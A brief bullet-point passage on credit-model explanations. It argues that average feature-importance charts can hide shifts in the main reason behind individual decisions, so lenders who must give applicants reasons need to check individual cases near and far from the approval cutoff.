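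- Checking only a chart of average importance can miss changes in the leading reason for individuals. A lender that has to give each applicant a reason should therefore run the check on individual cases, including some close to the cutoff and some far from it.
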